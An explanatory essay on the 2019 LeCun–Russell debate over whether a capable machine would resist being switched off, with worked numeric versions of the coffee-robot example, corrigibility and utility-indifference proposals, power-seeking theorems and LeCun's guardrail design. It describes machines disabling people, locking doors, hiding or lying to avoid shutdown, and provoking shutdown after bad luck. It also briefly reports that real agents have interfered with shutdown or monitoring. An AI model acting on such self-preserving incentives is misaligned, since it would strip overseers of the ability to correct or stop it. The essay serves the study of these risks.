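# The 2019 Facebook debate between Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell on built-in safeguards and the off switch

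## What LeCun, Russell and the others said in 2019

In autumn 2019, in the comments on a public Facebook post, several leading AI researchers debated whether a capable machine would resist being switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, argued that almost any fixed goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that competent designers would build safeguards into the goal and correct the goal when it failed.

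Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal pressed LeCun to answer Russell and later summed up both sides. Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton had won the 2018 Turing Award, which brought them the nickname "godfathers of A.I." (Fortune, 2023). The neuroscientist Tony Zador argued on LeCun's side. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, and Richard Mallah, an AI safety researcher, joined in. Ben Pace, of the discussion forum LessWrong, copied the comments into a single post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), and corrected some typos.

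An objective is the quantity that designers build a machine to maximise (a reward or utility) or minimise (a cost). An instrumental goal is one the machine pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a robot rewarded only for delivering coffee has an instrumental reason to stay on, because it cannot deliver coffee while it is off. Instrumental convergence is the claim that machines with very different objectives will have the same few instrumental goals, including survival and power.

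Russell framed his example as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a task. An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions available to the machine in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. The optimal solution is the rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward on average. The model can include a person, but what happens to that person doesn't count unless the reward depends on it.

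### Four years of argument before the thread

LeCun first made his side of the argument in press interviews. On 15 September 2015, in BBC News' *Intelligent Machines*, he said that people do bad things to each other because of drives in the human brain, such as self-preservation and a need for food that leads to a need for power. He saw "absolutely no reason to build robots that have the same kind of drives". Eight days later, Tech Insider published Del Prado's email interview with him, *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. LeCun expected future machines to have emotions of a sort, but no instinct for self-preservation and no jealousy. They would have destructive emotions only if people built them in. Both answers concern what designers deliberately put into a machine. LeCun did not discuss whether a machine might protect itself to achieve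 some other goal.

LeCun had already made two of his 2019 arguments in a Facebook post of early 2016, which Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduced and answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He added that if somebody did build a malevolent general intelligence, people could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. He labelled the post as not really serious. Muehlhauser assumed that the label covered only the narrow AI, and replied that nobody he knew of was worried about malevolence; the concern was that an AI's instrumental goals could harm people incidentally.

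Russell described the coffee robot in a June 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. He wrote that a machine cannot achieve its purpose if it is dead, so a robot told only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. The shorter wording, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", appeared that November in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote. The paper models a robot that can leave a human free to stop it. It credits the line to the magazine article, which makes the point in different words, and cites LeCun's Tech Insider interview for the opposite view. Russell used the line again in his April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, as the one thing the audience should remember.

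LeCun had not changed his view. In 2016 he told an audience at New York University that machines would not care about losing power because they lack the instinct, as Brown reported in *When the Singularity Comes, Will A.I. Fear Death?*. In March 2017, Vanity Fair printed an interview in which Russell called LeCun's BBC remarks "simply and mathematically false" and added that people had explained the point to him "in very simple terms". LeCun quoted the passage at length in the 2019 thread and complained that Russell had called him stupid. Russell had not used that word, though his remarks could easily be read that way.

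On 26 September 2019 Zador and LeCun published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said the two went together in human evolution, but that intelligence only provides the means to reach a goal and does not create a wish to dominate any more "than horns do". Living things have survival instincts because of natural selection, they argued, and AI never went through it. They pointed to female Asian elephants, which are clever and cooperative and have no clear dominance hierarchy, and suggested that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They listed weapons, lost jobs, inequality and "unknown unknowns" as more likely dangers of AI.

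This is a good argument against the idea that a machine will inherit an animal's urge to survive, but it doesn't apply to Russell's coffee robot, which has no urges.

### The coffee robot and LeCun's five replies

LeCun linked to the article on Facebook, and the first commenter in Pace's transcript, Elliot Olds, pointed out this gap. Olds wrote that a machine told to make as much money as possible in the stock market would resist shutdown because that would interfere with its goal, and that LeCun had never addressed this point directly.

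Russell then gave a minimal version of the coffee robot example. In his MDP, the only reward comes from fetching the coffee, a human has some probability, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, since any chance of shutdown lowers the expected reward. The model contains no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. Russell said nobody could address this point because it was "a simple mathematical observation". Two weeks after the article came out, The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) compared the example to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that makes paperclips until the whole world is a paperclip factory.

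Bengio asked LeCun for a response, and LeCun gave five:

1. The robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee. You can turn it off then.
2. One would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent and super-powerful machine open-ended objectives "without some safeguard terms in the objective".
3. Only "rather incompetent" designers would leave out a mechanism for adding new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour turns up. Humans have education and laws for this, on top of what evolution hardwired.
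4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs expose it to physical attack. A virus has far less intelligence than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, will win every time if it has similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

LeCun went on to say that instrumental convergence would matter only in a fantasy world where engineers could design super-intelligent machines yet were "ridiculously stupid to the point of giving it moronic objectives". A safeguard term is a part added to the objective that penalises the machine for harmful behaviour. LeCun did not call these terms guardrails in the thread, as that name came later. He also wanted people to be able to keep changing the objective, so he did not mean the safeguards to be a fixed list.

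LeCun conceded more than he acknowledged when he said that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has delivered the coffee. If the instinct disappears then, the robot had it on the way, even though nobody put it there. Russell had made this claim in 2016, and it is hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2015 interviews. From then on, the question was whether designers could reliably outweigh such a motive.

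Zador doubted that killing the human would ever be the best plan for a robot that people could retaliate against. Russell answered that his claim concerned the MDP as he had defined it, and that one does not refute 2+2=4 by changing one of the 2s to a 3. LeCun drew a comparison with cars. He agreed that a car without brakes would kill people, but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" His point was compatible with Russell's, since Russell was describing what follows when the objective contains only coffee, and LeCun was saying that no sane engineer would write that objective.

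LeCun added that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones. As evidence, he said that orangutans, which live mostly alone, do not seek to dominate. This evidence is thin, since his own article with Zador mentions that male orangutans occasionally fight for access to females. Later in the thread, he also relied on instrumental goals to explain why people obey the law.

### Whether designers can write the right objective

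Rossi thought it would be odd to give a machine the goal of fetching coffee and the ability to kill people without also giving it priorities that put human life above coffee. She saw value alignment, making a machine's objective match human values, as the way to do this. She acknowledged that it was still a research challenge, but she was more optimistic about it than Russell and expected a mix of symbolic reasoning and machine learning to help. Still, she asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned.

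Mallah gave two reasons: there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and people can make money by selling AI before it is safe enough. Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time." He blamed what he called the standard model of AI, in which engineers assume that the objective is fixed and fully known and build a machine to optimise it. His examples were social media systems that maximise clicks, photo-labelling software that minimises its total number of errors, and, borrowing from the inventor Danny Hillis, fossil fuel companies that maximise profit. He saw no hope of working out the correct values in advance and installing them, and wrote that "we need to change the way we do AI."

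LeCun replied that these problems belonged to law, economics and ethics rather than to AI as such, and that humanity had worked on them for millennia. Parents correct their children's hardwired values by teaching them. Laws add penalties that make "don't steal" an instrumental goal for anyone who wants to avoid punishment. Societies even do this to corporations and governments, which LeCun counted as super-human entities. He thought machines should be much easier to correct, because engineers can change the objective itself, whereas laws act on people only from outside. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without reprogramming it. He cited changes to Facebook's feed as a successful correction, but Russell took them as proof that the company had started with the wrong objective.

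LeCun conceded that the control of corporations and governments sometimes fails, and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. But he insisted that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with climate change. He wrote that nobody created the corporation to endanger humanity, yet fossil fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades ago, planned for it and outwitted everyone else. This was the most damaging reply in the exchange, because LeCun's own model of control was law acting on powerful organisations, and climate change is a case where correction came far too late. But Russell was arguing by analogy, and he did not show that a company, which consists of people with many motives, pursues profit as strictly as the robot in an MDP pursues coffee.

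LeCun and Russell also disagreed about timing. LeCun said that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained a system on some objective beforehand, and it then carried out its task without using that objective, so it could not depart from what it had learned. Machines that devised their own strategies existed only in games and simple simulations. Until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for one that worked in the real world, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Russell thought this a very weak argument. He was worried about any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, and he thought people could see that better optimisation would cause a problem without knowing how future systems would achieve it.

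### Machines built to stop other machines

LeCun's claim that a specialised machine would always defeat a rogue one led to a separate dispute. In his half-joking 2016 post, he had argued that the narrow machine could devote all its resources to the fight, while the malevolent one would also have to devote some to taking over the world. In 2019 he gave only the general rule that specialists win.

Zador suggested a variant of the idea, in which people might build "protector robots" whose sole purpose would be to stop other robots from killing humans. They would be at least as well armed as the coffee robots, which would make violence riskier for a coffee robot. He added that an omnipotent robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could instead put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch.

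Russell called the proposal "frankly terrifying, although I suppose the NRA would approve", a reference to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Of the forcefield, he said that a robot nobody can ever switch off was one of the outcomes he was trying to avoid. LeCun, unsure whether Russell meant him or Zador, answered that simple terms in the objective would prevent the bad behaviour, and that the other measures were escalating steps for the unlikely event that those terms failed.

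Russell never spelled out his objection, so Bengio did, saying that he was inferring it from the joke. Defensive robots might leave people worse off, he wrote, because they would carry weapons and could themselves have misaligned objectives. LeCun rejected Bengio's word "military" and wrote that such systems would be like the police, and that their "jurisdiction" would be "strictly AI systems, not humans". That does not answer Bengio's objection, because designers would also have to specify the jurisdiction correctly in the armed machine's objective.

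The same disagreement arose again, this time without reference to weapons. Bengio had suggested that future systems might surpass people in ways that foil attempts to give them harmless objectives. LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful systems to set the objectives, rather like the discriminator in a GAN. (In a GAN, or generative adversarial network, one neural network, the generator, produces imitations such as fake photographs, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from the real thing.) Bengio knew these methods well and was not reassured. He wrote that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a discriminator that no longer changes ends up producing a single kind of output. His point also applies to machines that supervise other machines, since a system that optimises hard against an imperfect judge may learn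 only what that judge happens to accept.

### Bengio's summary and LeCun's list

Midway through the thread, Bengio tried to summarize the disagreement. In his account, LeCun and Zador thought it would be stupid to give machines a drive to dominate, or to leave out rules that protect humans. Russell thought the danger could arise without such a drive, because some gap between the machine's objective and human values might always remain. A powerful enough machine could exploit that gap, as powerful corporations do when they act legally but immorally. Bengio saw the question as whether people could handle the gap. He was not certain that they could, but found it reasonable to think that they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, a figure neither of them had given, while Russell was not.

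Bengio agreed with LeCun that people have far more control over machines than over each other, and hoped that objectives learned from examples would hold up better than hard rules. He agreed with Russell that the risk was real enough to study now, and liked Russell's idea that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and avoid actions that might hurt them. He also worried that one power-hungry person might release a dangerous system, however well others had designed theirs. Zador accepted much of the summary, including that value alignment was important and unsolved, but still considered killer robots a distraction from more serious problems. Bengio has since grown more alarmed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune his warning that companies may bring about human extinction by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

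Near the end, LeCun listed what he and Russell might agree on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them whenever bad effects emerge. There should also be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as adults educate children. The two men perhaps still disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective that was both badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable".

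Russell did not reply to the list, but Bengio did. He wrote that a badly chosen objective did limited, local damage while agents were weak. As agents grow more powerful, he argued, the smarter ones can exploit the flaw more easily, each mistake does more harm, and people have less warning and time to react. LeCun's rule of correcting objectives when bad effects emerge depends on having that time.

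## The coffee robot with and without a safeguard

Russell gave no numbers for his coffee robot, but adding some makes it easier to see which objections to it work. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a 0.01 probability that the human will switch it off before it can deliver. The robot has a button that disables the human, and pressing it carries no penalty. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 0.99. If it presses the button, it always delivers the coffee and its expected reward is 1, so the optimal robot presses it. A lower chance of shutdown would shrink the difference but not eliminate it, which is why Russell could write "however small".

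### Penalties and the routes they miss

LeCun's remedy was a safeguard term. If the term subtracts a penalty c whenever the robot presses the button, pressing yields 1 − c and leaving the human alone still yields 0.99, so any penalty above 0.01 stops the robot. Designers do not need to know the chance of shutdown to set the penalty. The robot can never gain more than the coffee's full value of 1 by staying on, so a penalty above 1 is always enough. LeCun is right that one simple term stops the robot from pressing the button, and it would be foolish to leave it out.

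In a modified version, the kitchen has a door that the human must come through to reach the off switch. The robot can lock the door, but the short delay reduces its reward by 0.001. The designers did not think of the door, so the objective contains no penalty for locking it.

| What the robot does | Expected reward with no safeguard term | Expected reward with a penalty of 0.05 for pressing the button |
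|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Presses the button | 1 | 0.95 |
| Locks the door | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With the penalty, the robot locks the door instead of pressing the button. This is an improvement because nobody gets hurt, but the human still cannot switch the robot off. If the designers penalise locking the door as well, the robot uses whichever remaining method reduces its reward least, such as hiding or lying about where it is, as long as the reduction is less than 0.01. Zador's forcefield around the off switch is one such method.

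Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already objected to penalties on these grounds in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. They argued that if a machine still gains from misleading its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways to mislead them that fall outside the definition of "deception". They thought it a mistake to build a machine that runs such a search, even if its makers expect the search to fail. If a toaster design burns the bread, they wrote, the answer is not to add a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. The toaster comparison fits the coffee robot better than LeCun's comparison with brakes, because a car has no goal that getting around its brakes would serve.

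LeCun also wanted people to add new terms to the objective whenever bad behaviour turned up. In the model, that means penalising the robot for locking the door after somebody has found it locked. This works for bad behaviour that people notice and survive. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when machines learn from feedback, gaining power often leads to useful results that earn reward. If people punish only the cases they see, they may end up rewarding machines for gaining power discreetly or where nobody is watching.

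### Paying the robot for being switched off

A single penalty on anything that lowers the chance of shutdown might cover every route to avoiding it, including those nobody has thought of, but it would punish good conduct along with bad. A robot that makes good coffee lowers that chance, because its owner has less reason to switch it off. Soares and colleagues gave a similar example, in which a machine takes extra care that the machines it builds will obey shutdown commands. This may reassure the programmers and so make them less likely to press the button.

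The alternative is to remove the robot's motive to interfere by giving it a reward, s, if the human switches it off. Leaving the human alone is then worth 0.99 + 0.01s. If s is 0.5, that is 0.995, and the robot still does better by pressing a button that carries no penalty. If s is 2, the robot gets more for being off than for delivering coffee, so it gains by provoking the human into switching it off. The reward must be exactly 1 for the robot to have no reason to prevent or provoke a shutdown. When interference carries a penalty, s can be less exact. If locking the door is the only way to interfere, any s from 0.9 to 1 keeps the robot from locking it.

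Soares and colleagues proved that both failures occur in a more general model, in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They wanted the agent to shut down if the programmers pressed the button, but not to try to cause or prevent the press. They also wanted it to ensure that any machines it built obeyed shutdown commands, and otherwise to do its normal task. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent resists. If the reward is too high, an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

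A payment fixed in advance will not stay right for long. An agent that wins the lottery, to use their example, suddenly has more to lose from shutdown. They therefore adapted an idea from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator or of the person, unless its makers could make it indifferent to the explosion. In the 2015 version, the payment adjusts itself to each action the agent might take first:

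payment = (expected value of the normal task if nobody presses the button) − (expected value of shutting down if somebody does)

The agent receives this on top of whatever value its objective gives to shutting down, so it expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when told to and will not give up any value, however small, just to change the chance of a press. The coffee robot would leave the door unlocked, since locking it loses 0.001 and gains nothing. It would also reject other ways of changing that chance that lose value, including ones its designers had never imagined, which a list of penalties cannot cover.

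But the method gives the agent no reason to keep its off switch working. Suppose the robot can save 0.001 by sending the coffee on a cart that ignores shutdown commands. It will send the cart, however much harm the cart would do after a shutdown, because the method compensates for that harm in the robot's calculations. Soares and colleagues used heavy building machinery as their example, and proved that the agent will accept any loss of this kind for even the smallest saving.

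They also found that the agent would try to get itself shut down after bad luck. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads, when the agent gets 10. The reward for shutdown is set to match, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. An agent without an arm might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck so that people would switch it off.

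Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the news problem. They were less hopeful about the cart, and concluded that nobody yet had a solution that met all their requirements. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it switches itself off if it escapes human control. The paper argues that the danger of such an AI manipulating people into pressing the button is less serious than the 2015 paper suggested.

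LeCun's "simple terms in the objective" are enough to stop the robot from preventing its own shutdown in any way the designers can name. Finding a general term that also covers the ways they can't name turned out to be a research problem, at least for a machine that maximises its expected reward as strictly as the one in Russell's example.

### Retaliation, finished tasks and weak motives

Zador's objection was that attacking a human is risky, because other people will hit back. Let r be the chance that they stop the robot before it delivers the coffee. Pressing the button now yields 1 − r, so the robot presses only if r is below 0.01. For a household robot among armed and suspicious people, r would be far higher, and Zador's conclusion follows. But the threshold equals the robot's chance of being shut down if it doesn't press. If the human is walking towards the switch and will reach it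 with probability 0.5, the robot gains from any attack with a better than even chance of success. And r is lower for stronger robots, so this protection is weakest against the machines that Russell was worried about.

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Zador compared the coffee robot that kills people to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. He wrote that this is a solution, but not a natural or likely one. This is a fair point about killing, which is only one of many ways for the robot to stay on and probably one of the most dangerous to it. But it does not rule out locking doors, which provokes less retaliation and still leaves people without a working off switch.

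LeCun is right that, in the model, the motive ends with the delivery. Once the coffee has arrived, no further reward depends on the robot being on, so it gains nothing by resisting shutdown. A short errand can also give the robot little reason to scheme beforehand. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve itself would delay the milk. Similarly, the coffee robot does not lock the door if the delay would reduce its reward by more than 0.01.

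The robot has a stronger incentive to disable the human if the job continues. Suppose it earns 1 for each morning's coffee over 100 days, and each day there is a 0.01 chance that the human switches it off for good before the coffee arrives. If the robot leaves the human alone, it delivers about 63 coffees on average. If it disables the human on the first morning, it delivers all 100. The gain is about 37 coffees, compared with a hundredth of a coffee when there is only one to deliver. A penalty for disabling the human would have to be larger than the value of those 37 coffees to outweigh the gain. This is the sort of open-ended objective that LeCun agreed needed safeguards.

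LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones. The robot in the model has only an expected reward, not separate drives that could differ in strength, but the claim is partly right. In the single-delivery case, the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and ensuring that it stays on is worth 0.01. The value of staying on rises as shutdown becomes more likely, but it never exceeds the value of the coffee, which it reaches when shutdown is certain. Designers can therefore always set a hardwired penalty large enough to outweigh it, though the penalty stops only the behaviour it describes.

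### How many objectives favour staying on

The coffee example covers only one objective, but Russell had claimed that almost any objective would lead to the same behavior. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, was trying to prove a claim of that kind when the Facebook thread appeared. The resulting paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2021. It cites the thread and LeCun and Zador's article for the view that worries about machines seeking power come from treating machines like people.

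The theorem works by counting. Suppose the robot can end up in one of three final states: switched off, in the kitchen or in the hall. Three different rewards, say 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to these states in six orders. "Switched off" gets the 5 in two of them, and in the other four the optimal robot avoids shutdown. If there are 99 final states besides "switched off", it avoids shutdown in 99 of every 100 orders. The same holds for any other set of distinct rewards, because the argument depends only on the number of final states. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version, which also allows for chance and for machines that settle into a cycle of states. In the video game Pac-Man, which they use as an illustration, dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive, even though few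 of them resemble the game's real score.

The theorem requires the environment to be an MDP with a finite number of states, and the machine must be able to see which state it is in. The machine must also follow an optimal policy. For the shutdown result, it must maximize only its average reward over the very long run. Shutdown must be a state that it can never leave, and there must be other states in which it could remain. Turner and colleagues also have a result for machines that give more weight to early rewards, but it requires the environment to be symmetrical in ways that are hard to satisfy. They wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power, and they only conjectured that optimal machines would gather resources at other agents' expense.

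Turner thought the Facebook debate was badly confused because nobody in it had defined the question precisely. In Turner's view, the participants should have specified a model of the environment and the objectives they thought a machine might have, then argued about how likely power-seeking was to be optimal or to result from training. This criticism is fair to the thread as a whole but less fair to Russell, who did specify a model and an objective, and whose conclusion followed from them.

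The theorem supports Russell's "almost any", but only for objectives chosen at random. LeCun's designers choose theirs deliberately, and an objective with a good safeguard term may be one of the few that favour accepting shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but replied that this might be hard.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this point against them. Suppose a person values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but that does not mean the person narrowly escaped becoming one, because upbringing does not produce values at random. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of orderings that favor a crime without making the person more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that the theorem does not model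 training or the learning of values, so it is a poor guide to the goals a trained machine will have.

Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. His example replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can enter but never leave. If there are 98 dream states plus the kitchen and the hall, a dream state gets the highest reward in 98% of the possible reward orderings, so by the same reasoning most machines would go to Dreamland. One could reply that a clever machine would see that the dream states are much alike, but then the number of states would not decide its behaviour, and the original count would not be a good guide to it either. The objection therefore weakens the step from counting objectives to predicting what machines will do. It does not affect Russell's own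 example, because he stated the reward.

Even a machine that would benefit from power may not pursue it. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Those values have the same effect as a large safeguard term. Gallow makes the related point that being a billionaire would be useful, but most people sensibly do not devote their lives to becoming one. In Gallow's model, a machine with randomly chosen desires showed some bias towards choices that keep more choices open later, but no general bias towards survival or gathering resources.

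Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. Using decision trees in place of MDPs, Tarsney proves that a machine with random goals is more likely to choose an option that clearly gives it more power. Often, though, neither option clearly gives more power. A machine whose goals are satisfied by most outcomes benefits from protection against the few bad ones, while a machine whose goals are satisfied by few outcomes benefits from better odds of reaching those few, and no single ranking of power fits both. The prediction that machines will seek power is strongest where a machine has a good chance of near-absolute power. It is much weaker where many parties hold power and seeking more of it is dangerous, which is roughly the world Zador had in mind.

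### Trained systems and the agents of 2026

Neither the theorem nor the objections to it can show what real systems will do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged that trained machines need not be even approximately optimal, and they extended the work to other kinds of decision-maker, including ones that learn. Turner has since said that it was a mistake to focus on the optimal policies for a reward.

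LeCun's more practical reason for setting the question aside in 2019 was that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That reason no longer holds. Engineers still train language models beforehand, but many of these models now work as agents. Tarsney describes an arrangement in which a user states a goal in ordinary language, a language model draws up a plan, and software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. By 2026 such agents were doing long tasks, including programming, with little supervision. Some agents have interfered with attempts to shut them down or monitor them.

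Such behaviour does not prove that Russell's mechanism is at work, because an agent might interfere with its shutdown out of a habit learned in training, without working out that shutdown would keep it from achieving its goal. But it is no longer possible to dismiss the subject as idle speculation.

Thorstad is more reassured by language models. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model did not interpret the goal as crudely as the coffee robot would. But the answer is weak evidence of how the model would act, since answering a question about a plan is different from carrying out a long task in which the off switch gets in the way.

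LeCun would probably reply that these agents are the wrong test of his argument. He proposes a machine that chooses its actions by checking them against built-in objectives with safeguard terms, and a language model does not work that way. Its restraint comes from training and may fail in situations the training did not cover. If that is right, the incidents are evidence against language models, and his own design is still untested.

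## LeCun's hard-wired guardrails and the problem of correcting them

Three years after the thread, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed a machine with safeguards built into its objective. The machine would predict the consequences of possible actions and pick the ones that best meet that objective. LeCun called the work a position paper, and the complete machine was still a long-term vision in 2026. By then he had left Meta and was executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that has raised over $1 billion to develop the approach.

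### How the machine chooses an action

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife to the dishwasher while somebody stands nearby. In LeCun's design it would go through these steps:

1. The perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the current state of the kitchen.
2. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as swinging the arm straight across the room.
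3. The world model, the part that predicts what actions would lead to, works out the state of the kitchen after each action.
4. The cost module gives every predicted state a number and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the prediction and scoring until it settles on a cheap plan.
6. The robot carries out the first action or two, looks again and makes a new plan.

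LeCun split the cost into two parts in *World Models* (2026), his slides for a lecture at Brown University. The task cost applies to the final predicted state, where the knife should be in the dishwasher. Guardrail costs apply to each predicted state on the way, so a plan that ends well still scores badly if the blade passes close to somebody.

The 2022 paper gives the cost of a state s as

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

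IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which designers hard-wire and learning cannot change. TC is the critic, a trainable part that learns to predict the intrinsic cost, so that the robot can allow for consequences beyond the states it simulates. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v to suit the task. A permanent guardrail term has no effect if its weight is zero, so designers would have to hard-wire the weight as well as the term.

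LeCun suggested intrinsic costs for overheating, excessive force, low energy reserves and seeing people in pain, and rewards for curiosity and for human company and praise. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds damage to the machine and violations of hard-coded rules. LeCun's list now contained something close to both self-preservation and a need for food, drives he had seen no reason to give robots in 2015.

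Planning is slow, so the design has a faster mode. A separate network learns to copy the actions that planning produced, and the robot can then act at once without using the world model or the cost. This means no guardrail checks an action before the robot takes it. A habit that was safe in the situations where the robot learned it might not be safe in others.

### Penalties and hard limits

The 2022 formula adds guardrail costs to task costs, and the robot chooses the action with the lowest total. Suppose that waiting for the person to move away has a task cost of 10, while swinging the knife past them has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 5. The swing's total is 7, so the robot swings. If designers double the guardrail's weight, the total rises to 12 and the robot waits, but it will swing again if a more urgent job raises the cost of waiting above 12. A very large penalty prevents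 this when the value of the task has a known upper limit, as it did for the coffee robot.

With a hard constraint, the planner instead rejects every plan that brings the blade within, say, a metre of a person, however urgent the task is. It then picks the best plan that remains.

LeCun has described guardrails both as costs and as constraints. His 2026 slides label them as costs but have the machine accomplish its task "subject to safety guardrails", the usual wording for a constraint. In a reply to Bengio, reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he wrote that the system must, by construction, obey them. Only a hard constraint would justify that claim. But a robot that may not take any risk of hurting somebody could never move, so designers have to choose an acceptable risk. They also have to decide what the robot does when no plan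 qualifies, because stopping is sensible in a kitchen but dangerous on a motorway. Even a hard constraint applies only to what the world model predicts, so it does not protect a person who steps backwards unexpectedly.

LeCun gave examples of guardrails in 2025, after Hinton proposed giving AI nurturing instincts. The Decoder reported that LeCun wanted submission to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. The simple rules are the most convincing part of the proposal, because a robot can measure the distance between its arm and a person. It is much less clear what a robot would measure to tell whether it is being submissive or empathetic.

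LeCun argues that such machines would be safer than language models. He called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design" in a talk (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*), whereas language models depend on fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good behaviour. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that training examples never cover every question, and that the model's answers to the questions they miss can be nonsense. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) quotes him as saying that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without doing so "might be dangerous".

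Checking each plan before acting is an advantage because the check also runs in situations that the trainers didn't anticipate. But the world model also learns from data, and its predictions may fail in those same situations. The contrast with language models is also less sharp than LeCun suggests. He told Manyika that some language-model systems already generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, though he called this a very primitive form of search. The guardrails still need testing. In the robot-planning example in his slides, the system minimizes only the distance between the predicted result and a target, with no guardrail.

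### What a guardrail has to detect

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought LeCun's design might lead to controllable machines, but only if somebody solved the hard problem of what code to put in the intrinsic cost. He wrote in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows the answer.

He began with the terms LeCun had suggested. Russell's coffee argument applies to these too, since a robot penalized for a low battery has a reason to make sure people cannot withhold electricity, whether by sweet-talking them or by finding its own supply. Removing the battery term would not be enough, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same motive.

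LeCun had not explained how a robot would recognise human joy or distress, so Byrnes filled in a plausible method. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score it from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the scores, and designers would then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

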